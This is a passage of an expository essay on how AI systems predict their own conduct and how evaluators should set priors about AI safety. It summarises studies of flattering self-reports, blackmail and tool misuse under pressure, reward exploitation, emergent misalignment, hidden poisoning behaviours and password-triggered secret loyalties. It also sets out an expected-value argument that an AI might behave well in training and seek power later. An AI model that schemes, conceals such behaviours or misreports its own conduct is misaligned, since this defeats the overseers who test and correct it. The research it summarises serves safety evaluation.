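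Thompson sampling, a different way of choosing actions, avoids the lock. An agent that uses it draws one environment at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary prior, so the agent would often depart from π and discover that nothing terrible happens. However, it must try the departures to learn this. Leike's bound on the reward lost while learning requires an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes, and an agent that leaks a database or deletes a backup may be unable to recover.

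### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Unlike AIXI, language models learn to predict text, including records of what people and other agents did. Developers can turn such a predictor into an agent by having it carry out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that can result, the auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

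In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from the records of an expert who always knew where the prize was and always opened that box. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then makes the same inference from its own choice and becomes certain that it will win, although its chance is 1/2.

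Ortega and colleagues correct the error by treating the model's own actions as interventions. The model may learn from what happens after an action but not from the fact that it took the action. They compared the two methods on a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert in the model's training picked the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of them, it chose the same bad machine 19 times and won only five times. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it moved towards the best machine.

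The probabilities explain why the model kept choosing a machine after losing on it. If the model treats both its choice and the loss as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Losing on it multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds still double overall.

The hidden fact may also be which type of agent is acting. Suppose a model's training data come from two types of agent. Careful agents wrote 90% of the records and cut a corner at 1% of steps, while careless agents wrote the rest and cut a corner at 50% of steps. The model starts with a 5.9% chance of cutting a corner. If it happens to cut one, it reads that output and assigns 85% probability to the agent in the record being careless. Its chance of cutting a corner at the next step then rises to about 42%, although nothing else about the model has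 changed.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, identify a related error about an agent's future conduct, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In one of their games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The best player always chooses diamonds. Suppose a model learned from players who chose at random. They won a quarter of the games they opened with a diamond and half of those they opened with a heart, so two thirds of their wins began with a heart. If the model imitates the winners, it therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. It would play perfectly after opening with a diamond, but its first choice reflects the much worse play of the agents it learned from.

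More training data of the same kind would not fix either error, because the model already predicts that data correctly. Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the model on its own games, labelled with who won. In the card game, if each round of training uses only the wins from the round before, the chance of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the original players sometimes tried every action. However, incoherence disappears only in the limit.

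Their experiments with small models fit this. In a game about opening a padlock, experts knew a code that the model could only partly learn, and the model wrongly inferred that its own guesses were correct. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measure of incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. Douglas and colleagues tested only toy games and leave full-scale language models to later work, but they suggest that the training that turns a language model into an assistant reduces both errors in a similar way.

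The results have to come from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply feeding a model's own text back into its training data will only confirm the model's delusions.

### An agent that learns its rate of safe action from itself

Suppose an agent gets no outside feedback and begins with a uniform prior over its own rate of safe action. At each step it acts safely with probability equal to its current credence that it will, then updates by Laplace's rule. After s safe actions in n steps, its probability of acting safely on the next step is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

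This process is called a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one white ball, for a safe action, and one black ball, for an unsafe one. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After two draws, the chance of two white balls is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two black balls is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, the probability of any particular sequence with s safe actions out of n is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/[s!(n − s)!] such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), so every number of safe actions from 0 to n is equally likely.

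As n grows, the agent's rate of safe action converges to a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it has a 90% chance of being below 0.9 and a 10% chance of being below 0.1. Early actions strongly affect this long-run rate. Its chance of ending above 0.9 is 19% if the first action happens to be safe, but only 1% if it happens to be unsafe.

The agent never makes a forecasting error, because its chance of acting safely always equals its credence, as in Leap. Its credence also approaches its long-run rate of safe action. An outside evaluator would notice nothing odd, because the record has the same probabilities as that of an agent whose rate was drawn uniformly at random at the start and then fixed. The uniform prior initially expressed ignorance about the agent's disposition, but by acting on it, the agent makes it the distribution from which that disposition is drawn.

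Other Beta priors correspond to urns that start with different numbers of balls, and the long-run rate then follows the chosen Beta distribution.

| Starting balls (safe, unsafe) | Chance that the first action is safe | Chance that the long-run rate is below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (uniform) | 0.50 | 90% |
| ½, ½ (Jeffreys) | 0.50 | 80% |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 39% |
| 99, 1 | 0.99 | 0.003% |

A developer who chooses the prior for an agent of this kind is choosing how the agent will probably behave. The confident prior in the last row produces much safer agents than the uniform prior, even though the developer had no evidence for it beforehand.

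The example assumes that only the agent's self-prediction affects what it does. A real system's training also gives it tendencies that don't depend on what it expects of itself, and these could easily outweigh the effect of self-prediction. The agent also treats its own actions as evidence of a fixed hidden rate, which is the error that Ortega and colleagues describe. Correcting this error would not make the agent safe, because an agent that learned nothing from its own actions would keep its credence at 1/2 and act safely half the time.

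Feedback helps if there is enough of it. Suppose a developer catches some of the agent's unsafe actions and has the agent record a safe action in place of each one. With no corrections, the average chance of an unsafe action across many such agents stays at 50%. If the developer corrects half of the unsafe actions, the average falls to about 2.4% after 1,000 steps. If she corrects only one in ten, it is still about 27%, because the agent treats each uncorrected unsafe action as evidence that it will act unsafely again.

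### Agents that include themselves in the world they predict

AIXI has a goal but no model of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter and mostly at Google, describes an agent that has both, whereas the urn agent has only a self-model. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including how the agent will act and how the world will respond. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself in the same way as about everything else, and it updates its credences on its own actions as well as its observations.

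An earlier design called Self-AIXI also predicted its own actions, but it kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. In the new framework, what an agent believes about itself can be evidence about the world, and vice versa. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its choice as unconnected to the copy's will defect. An embedded agent can reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, and so cooperate.

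This looks like the reasoning that Ortega and colleagues call a delusion, except that here the agent's choice is connected to what the agent infers from it. A copy running the same program will make the same choice, whereas a model's random choice of box is unrelated to where the prize is.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge on the truth if its prior has a "grain of truth", which roughly means that it gives positive weight to the actual universe. This condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its prior. Adding the agent's policy to its list of hypotheses changes the prior, which may change the policy to one that is not on the list. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by constructing a set of hypotheses rich enough to contain the agents that reason with it. This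 self-consistency requirement is like the one in FixDT, but it applies to the whole set of hypotheses rather than to a single credence.

The framework also requires a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible action some positive probability, even one it would never choose. Otherwise it could not work out what would follow from an action it was certain not to take, because probabilities conditional on that action would be undefined. An agent in this framework can therefore predict its own actions while deliberating, and it needs credences about its options in order to compare them.

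Self-prediction can also replace long-range planning. One version of the agent looks only one step ahead and uses its model of itself to estimate what it will do after that. As it observes itself choosing well, it comes to expect good choices later, which makes its estimates more accurate and its next choice better. Retraining reduces predictor-policy incoherence in a similar way. Under further assumptions, the short-sighted agent ends up acting like one that plans ahead without limit.

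The convergence theorem does not guarantee safety, since an embedded agent with a harmful goal would learn to predict its own harmful actions correctly. The framework is also a mathematical idealization, and current systems may not meet its conditions.

### Language models as self-predictors

An informal proposal from 2026, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, goes further and suggests that language models have no separate goal or reward function, only predictions. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action for a person who knows that she grabs the glass whenever she believes she will. A goal is a belief that is both probable and dependent on the predictor's actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for her, but "the sun will rise" is not, because it does not depend on her actions,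 and neither is "I will freeze", because it is improbable.

If this is right, every action is structured somewhat like Leap, and a model's expectations about itself are a large part of its disposition. The proposal therefore implies that a model will misbehave whenever misconduct is the easiest continuation for it to predict, as in a test whose story plainly leads up to blackmail. This is the proposal's explanation for why Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes misbehaves in tests that it recognises as artificial. But a model with ordinary goals might do the same if it thought that nothing in the test was real, so the misbehaviour is only weak evidence for the proposal.

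The definitions also leave out long-term goals that seem unlikely at first. A child who will one day win an Olympic medal doesn't yet believe that she will. The proposal suggests that such a goal is a bias towards one belief, strong enough to make other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adapt to it. The 99 safe balls in the urn are a crude version of such a bias, since a few unsafe actions hardly change what the agent expects of itself. The proposal admittedly lacks a full mathematical model of a self-predicting agent, so it cannot yet specify how strong a bias must be or how training would produce one.

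## What experiments show about AI systems' knowledge and expectations of their own conduct

If language models can predict their own behavior, an evaluator could learn about a model's dispositions by asking it. Several experiments from 2026 test how reliable its answers would be. Others test whether what a model has learned to expect of AI systems affects how it behaves.

### Comparing predictions with behaviour

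*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared language models' predictions about themselves with what the models did, using nine evaluations that ranged from factual knowledge to blackmail. It tested six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It ran each leading model both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

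Each evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a certain way under several conditions. For example, the test of whether a model gives in to objections uses academic subjects as conditions and measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. The researchers calculated the correlation between the measured rates and the predicted rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 means that they do not track it. A model can therefore score well if it knows where it is most likely to misbehave, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall.

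A model might do this simply by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. To check, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and tried predicting each model from the answers and behaviour of the others.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
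| The model on itself, from its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A separate model, from the same record | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model on AI in general, from the same items | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself worked only about as well as asking the general question, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). The +0.53 figure relies on measurements of other models in the same conditions, so it is not a fair target for self-knowledge, but it is relevant to an evaluator who has such measurements and wants the best available prior.

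Self-predictions may contain a little information specific to the model. Once the researchers adjusted for the average behaviour of other models, self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in to objections, and some of it could reflect careful reading of the items rather than self-knowledge. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', although the data cannot rule out a modest improvement.

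The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. When models could see the exact test items, the difference was 0.09. In the test of misusing tools under pressure, self-reports were on average 0.42 below the measured rate, and most models said they would never do it. An evaluator who used such answers as a prior would start out too confident in S.

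### Training a model on its own record

A developer might hope to improve a model's self-reports by fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on the models' own records from a separate set of questionnaires. The models had to predict how much more readily they would affirm a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no".

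The training greatly improved these predictions, but it also changed the behaviour. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from +0.46 to +0.93, while the predicted tendency itself shifted by 0.27. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions matched its earlier behaviour (+0.95) better than its new behaviour (+0.85). Gemma 4 31B's behaviour shifted by only 0.05, so its new predictions matched its behaviour before and after training about equally well.

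Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Like a self-consistent credence, a useful prediction must be correct after the model learns it, and repeated retraining may not produce such a prediction. The experiment does not show that the new prediction caused the change in behaviour, since any fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

The models also learned only a narrow skill. In another version, they learned to predict a feature of their next answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across the main evaluations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

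This narrowness helps to explain why earlier studies were more encouraging. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on that behaviour. Each prediction concerned a single prompt. A model may compute something about its next answer while it reads the prompt, but that computation need not represent its failure rate across hundreds of situations.

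*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another positive result, in which researchers fine-tuned models to weigh the features of a choice according to random numbers, then asked in a separate conversation how much each feature had counted. The reports correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while reports from models without this training showed almost no correlation. The models could not have guessed random weights from common sense, but the training might have stored a fact about their preferences instead of enabling them to observe their own decisions. An evaluator can use a stored fact if it is correct, but later training may change the behaviour without updating the fact.

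Other tests have found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own inner states. In one, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched the probabilities they themselves gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that reports this result, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

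### Priors from similar systems

The strongest predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study used no input from the model whose behavior it predicted. This supports the common forecasting practice of starting from the record of similar cases and adjusting for what is special about the new one. Asking a model about itself mostly yields its general theory of AI assistants, along with the flattering bias, and measurements of other assistants are a better source of information about how assistants generally behave.

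How well this works depends on the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Self-prediction from the exact items | Average behaviour of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed scoring scheme | +0.29 | +0.89 |
| Factual knowledge | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| Giving in to objections | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| Handing a customer over to a person | +0.22 | +0.38 |
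| Demographic bias | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Blackmail and similar misconduct | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Breaking an airline's booking rules | +0.11 | −0.09 |

Models largely find the same subjects hard, so one model's results on factual knowledge are a good guide to another's. In the airline test, a simulated customer keeps demanding a change that the company's rules forbid. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation in this test is specific to each model, compared with 4% for factual knowledge. The average of other models is therefore useless for predicting how a given model will behave in the test, and the model's own predictions are hardly better. The correlations behind these comparisons rest on only seven conditions per model, but they suggest that an evaluator has to measure this behaviour directly.

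The Beta priors used earlier for test records can also express how much to rely on similar systems. The average record of earlier models should carry far less weight when those models varied widely. Suppose earlier models failed in 1% of episodes on average. If their failure rates had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, a suitable prior for the next model has α = 10 and β = 990, equivalent to a record of 1,000 episodes. If the standard deviation was about 3 points, a suitable prior has α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, equivalent to only ten episodes. After 100 clean episodes with the new model, the mean estimate of its failure rate is 0.91% under the first prior and 0.09% under the second.

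Independent evidence indicates that models from different developers behave alike in some respects. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,000 dilemmas in which a user asks for advice. Ten models from different families agreed on average at least 83% of the time, even where human opinion was almost evenly divided. The models' self-reported values predicted their advice poorly. Many models endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended impulsive actions.

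AI systems that give similar everyday advice may still differ in rare and dangerous conduct. In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano never misbehaved in any of 24 conditions, with 20 runs of each, although other models did. If their clean record is genuine, a prior based on the whole group would have been too pessimistic about these three. But Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out that some models recognised the tests, in which case the record would be misleading. Similar systems may also share a defect that no test has yet revealed, so a long record across many models may contain less independent evidence than it seems to.

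### Models that describe themselves as harmful

Some models report that they have changed for the worse. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful in many other ways. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

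At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, without showing them examples of their own conduct. On a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 versions, the ranking by self-rating correlated at 0.79 with the ranking by measured harmfulness.

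The self-ratings were less reliable as evidence of recovery. Among the models trained on trivia, corrective training reduced average harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the smaller models in particular kept giving harmful answers after their self-descriptions had largely returned to normal. A developer who relied on self-reports to confirm the repair could have stopped the corrective training too early.

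*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), Weckauff's next study, found a sharper inconsistency between how models describe themselves and how they behave. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet on 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions respectively, those last three versions gave at least one harmful answer in ten.

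The same split appeared when the researchers showed each version one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The version trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. In a preliminary look inside the models, the researchers found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment involved almost unrelated patterns of activity, which would allow training to change one without the other.

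The models' answers also depended on how the question was asked. The three versions that always chose the aligned description still rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale of misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model. These ratings are close to the average of 0.36 that Vaugrante and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code. Asking a model to rate itself before and after training may therefore reveal a change that doesn't show up when it chooses between two descriptions.

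### How both sets of results can be right

Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly in how harmful they were. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether an ordinary model could predict which situations brought out its worst behaviour. A model's predictions about itself can be informative for the first kind of comparison but not the second. Suppose one version behaves harmfully 5%, 10% and 15% of the time in three kinds of situation, and another does so 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. If the first predicts 0% for every kind and the second predicts 50% for every kind, their predictions correctly identify the more harmful version but don't show which kind of situation is worst for either.

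A model's self-description can match its conduct without the model observing itself. If harmful training makes a model play a malicious character, the model may describe itself as malicious because such a character would say so. Weckauff and colleagues offer this explanation for the versions whose descriptions matched their conduct. It implies that self-reports are useful when training changes the whole character, but misleading when training changes conduct and the model still describes itself as a helpful assistant.

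An evaluator should therefore give more weight to an admission than to a denial. Suppose safe models always choose the aligned description and half of harmful models do too, roughly as in the six versions of Qwen. A credence of 0.8 that a model is safe then rises only to 0.89 after an "aligned" answer, but falls to 0 after a "misaligned" one. If nearly all harmful models deny misconduct, as most did in the test of misusing tools, a denial leaves the credence close to 0.8. None of these experiments gave the models a strong reason to hide what they knew, but a scheming system would have one.

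### Making hidden behaviour easier to report

Researchers can also alter a model to make it describe what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with deliberately hidden behaviours and one version without any. One of the seven added a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only to those for fish. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, and a model asked an ordinary question about itself tends to reply that it is helpful and harmless.

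The method needs the model's fine-tuning data. It compares the model's internal activity on those data with its activity on neutral text, and treats the average difference as a signature of what the model learned. An adapter, a small add-on to the model, then learns to keep that signature active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also keeps the answers in ordinary English, since otherwise a model with a hidden habit of switching to French might start answering in French.

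The method produced some correct reports for each of the seven hidden behaviours. An earlier method trains one adapter on many example models and applies it to new ones. Its rate of correct reports on the same seven behaviours ranged from zero to 100%, and where it failed, its reports usually described an invented behaviour instead. The new method roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours.

These reports give an evaluator hypotheses to test. Someone who learns that a model may poison fish recipes can ask it for a hundred fish recipes, which is far more informative than making a thousand random requests. The reports are weaker evidence about dispositions that didn't come from an identifiable set of training examples. If scheming arose gradually during a long and varied training run, researchers might have no suitable data for extracting its signature.

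### Changing what a model reads about AI

The other question is whether a model's expectations about AI affect its conduct. In the best-known experiment, Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two others on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations. The other's showed AI systems behaving well and explained why the systems had rejected the alternative.

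The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. For example, a model designing its successor had to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the rest, to see whether the effect would carry over.

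| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. Documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect that did not extend to new situations.

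All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the initial training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so trying the method takes much less compute. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was now less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

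These effects are large, but they were measured on small models with simple questions. Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each kind of text, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. Their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use. The documents about aligned AI also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

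### Why reading about AI is not the same as holding a credence

These results do not measure the response function, because the experiment does not establish that more optimistic text raises a model's credence in S or that a higher credence produces better behaviour. Tice and colleagues varied what the models read, not the models' credence in their own safety. The documents that worked best also demonstrated good conduct and gave reasons for it, so a model could have learned to imitate the conduct without forming any expectation about itself.

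The model trained on documents about misaligned AI did not remain the worst after post-training, which counts against the simplest version of the idea, that expecting misconduct produces misconduct. The scores from before post-training are also ambiguous. At that stage, a language model that chooses an option is in effect predicting what an AI assistant would do, so a score of 9% reflects the model's predictions about assistants as much as its own conduct.

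*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) mentions an experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes closer to testing expectations. Models exploited flaws in their rewards more often when given documents stating that language models do this, and less often when given documents stating the opposite. But the researchers changed beliefs about language models in general rather than a model's beliefs about itself in particular. A direct test would give otherwise identical models different credences in their own safety, without showing them examples of good or bad conduct, and confirm that they relied on those credences when deciding, for example, whether to ask for permission.

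*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the main critical test of the method, also shows that what a model endorses can differ from what it does. The paper used models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of invented documents. In the main experiment, a model assigns ships to trading routes. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of ethical rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

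When the two motives later conflicted, models that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of cases, and models that had read about profit followed that motive in 92%. This supports the idea that documents can settle how a model interprets ambiguous training. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. It still knew the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before.

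The result resembles Bayesian updating, since the ambiguous examples favour neither motive and the outcome therefore depends on the starting point. The drop from 90% to 13% cuts the odds on the charter by a factor of about 60. If each of the 164 conflicting examples contributed equally, each would cut the odds by only about 2.5%. Training does not literally follow Bayes' theorem, and the percentages describe choices rather than credences. But the comparison shows how a small amount of evidence can overcome a strong initial tendency when most of the other evidence is neutral.

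Other changes to the procedure weakened the effect. In one test, the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without demonstrating them. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose profit anyway. Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods than those the researchers could reproduce. Even so, a developer can't assume that an expectation instilled early will survive later training, or that a model will act on an expectation it still expresses.

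### Misaligned without knowing it

If self-descriptions and conduct can differ this much, a system might be dangerous and sincerely expect to be safe. The essay *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* examines this possibility. It calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently and behaves egregiously in some situations, and unknowingly misaligned if it is also less confident than its human overseers that it will behave this way. For example, an AI might behave well because it has never considered taking power, then decide to take it when an obvious opportunity arises. Another might have a secret loyalty that only a password activates.

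The essay estimates that about 4.5% of misaligned AIs in the near future would be unknowingly misaligned. It multiplies three rough guesses:

- a 25% chance that the AI cannot learn its goals by introspection
- a 30% chance that it cannot infer them from its past behaviour or by imagining future situations
- a 60% chance that humans can discover them through experiments but the AI cannot

The product is correct only if each guess assumes that the earlier conditions hold. An AI that is poor at introspection may well be poor at reflection too. If the second chance were 60% in such cases, the total would be 9%. The first guess may also be too low, given Blandfort and Pawar's later results. Raising it to 75% and leaving the others unchanged gives 13.5%. But the essay is about future systems, which may be better at introspection, especially if developers train them for it.

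The 4.5% also leaves out cases in which neither the AI nor its overseers know about the misalignment, because the definition requires the overseers to know more than the AI. Those cases are worse for the evaluator. The figure applies only to misaligned AIs, so someone who thinks a given system has a 10% chance of being misaligned would put the chance that it is unknowingly misaligned in this sense at only 0.45%.

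The essay argues that an AI can have a reason to scheme if it only suspects what its goals are. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.1 to having some long-term goal for which extra power would be worth 100, and that it would lose 1 by seeking power if it has no such goal. The expected gain from seeking power is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1, so the AI has a reason to behave well in training and gain power later, in case it has such a goal. Its prior about its own goals can then affect its conduct before it has any evidence about what they are. The argument assumes that an AI without such a goal would lose little by seeking power, which is false of an AI that already cares about obeying its developers.

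Unknowing misalignment would also defeat some safeguards. A lie detector would not flag an AI that sincerely predicts that it will behave well, and reading the AI's reasoning would not reveal a plan that the AI had not yet formed. Tests of behaviour could still work if they included the situations that trigger the misconduct.

A commenter on the essay argued that the possibility is much easier to believe if we don't assume that an AI has one coherent set of goals. A model can take on many characters over a long task, and the one answering an evaluator's questions may not be able to predict what another would do. The author agreed. The versions of Qwen that gave harmful advice while identifying as aligned are consistent with this view, although nobody has shown that they pursue goals.

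Overseers who discovered such a case of misalignment would have to decide whether to tell the AI. The essay suggests that telling the AI could make a deal possible, but could also lead it to pursue its harmful goal more coherently. The experiments with training documents do not show which effect would be stronger, because they changed what models read about AI in general and gave no model evidence of its own misalignment.

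## Acting when no single prior is justified

An evaluator who cannot defend one prior over the others can keep several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* represents this state of belief as a set of probability functions. When evidence arrives, she drops any function that gave it zero probability and conditions the rest on it. She then works out the expected result of each action under every remaining function and picks the action whose worst expected result is best.

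This set-based rule selects an action directly, so the evaluator never has to settle on one credence. The worst-case rule for accuracy selects a credence instead. Williamson's argument also ends in a credence, even though it compares worst expected losses. An evaluator who has a credence can then calculate expected values in the ordinary way.

### A deployment decision

Suppose that deploying an agent for a million episodes brings a gain of 1 if no serious failure occurs and a loss of 100 if one does. Not deploying it brings neither gain nor loss. After 1,000 clean test episodes, the probability of a clean million was about 99.9% under the prior that put half its weight on a failure rate of zero, and about 0.1% under the uniform prior. The expected value of deploying is therefore

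- 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about +0.9, under the optimistic prior
- 0.001 × 1 − 0.999 × 100, or about −99.9, under the uniform prior

If both priors are in the evaluator's set, the worst expected value is −99.9 for deploying and 0 for not deploying, so she does not deploy.

Because the possible loss is so large, many other evaluators would also refuse to deploy. Deploying breaks even only when the probability of S is 100/101, or about 99.01%. Someone who averaged the two probabilities would refuse unless she gave the optimistic one a weight of more than 99.1%. The choice of rule matters more when the possible loss is smaller. Suppose the loss from a failure were only 0.5. An evaluator who used the worst-case rule for accuracy would have a credence of 1/2, expect a gain of 0.25, and deploy. An evaluator who used the set-based rule would refuse, because the worst expected value would still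 be about −0.5.

More clean tests could change the decision, but only if they raised the probability of S above 99.01% under every prior in the set. The uniform prior reaches that figure only after about 100 million clean episodes, a hundred times the length of the deployment. Another kind of evidence could change the decision much faster. Suppose engineers build a barrier outside the agent, and inspecting it justifies certainty that the failure rate is below 1 in 200 million. Every prior consistent with this limit gives S a probability of at least 99.5%, so the worst expected value of deploying rises to about +0.5.

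Some sets of priors make further tests useless. Suppose one prior in the set gives a 2% chance that the agent is a schemer that recognises every test and would almost certainly cause a serious failure at some point in a million episodes. Clean test results never reduce that 2%, so the probability of S never rises above 98% under this prior. The evaluator would need tests the agent could not recognise, or evidence about its motives.

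Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, under which an action is permissible if it is best under at least one prior in the set. In this example, both deploying and not deploying pass, so Levi's rule doesn't give the evaluator an answer, whereas the set-based rule does by using the most pessimistic prior. Bradley, whose thesis on scientific uncertainty discusses Levi's rule and several others, concludes that deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

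### When new information leads to a worse decision

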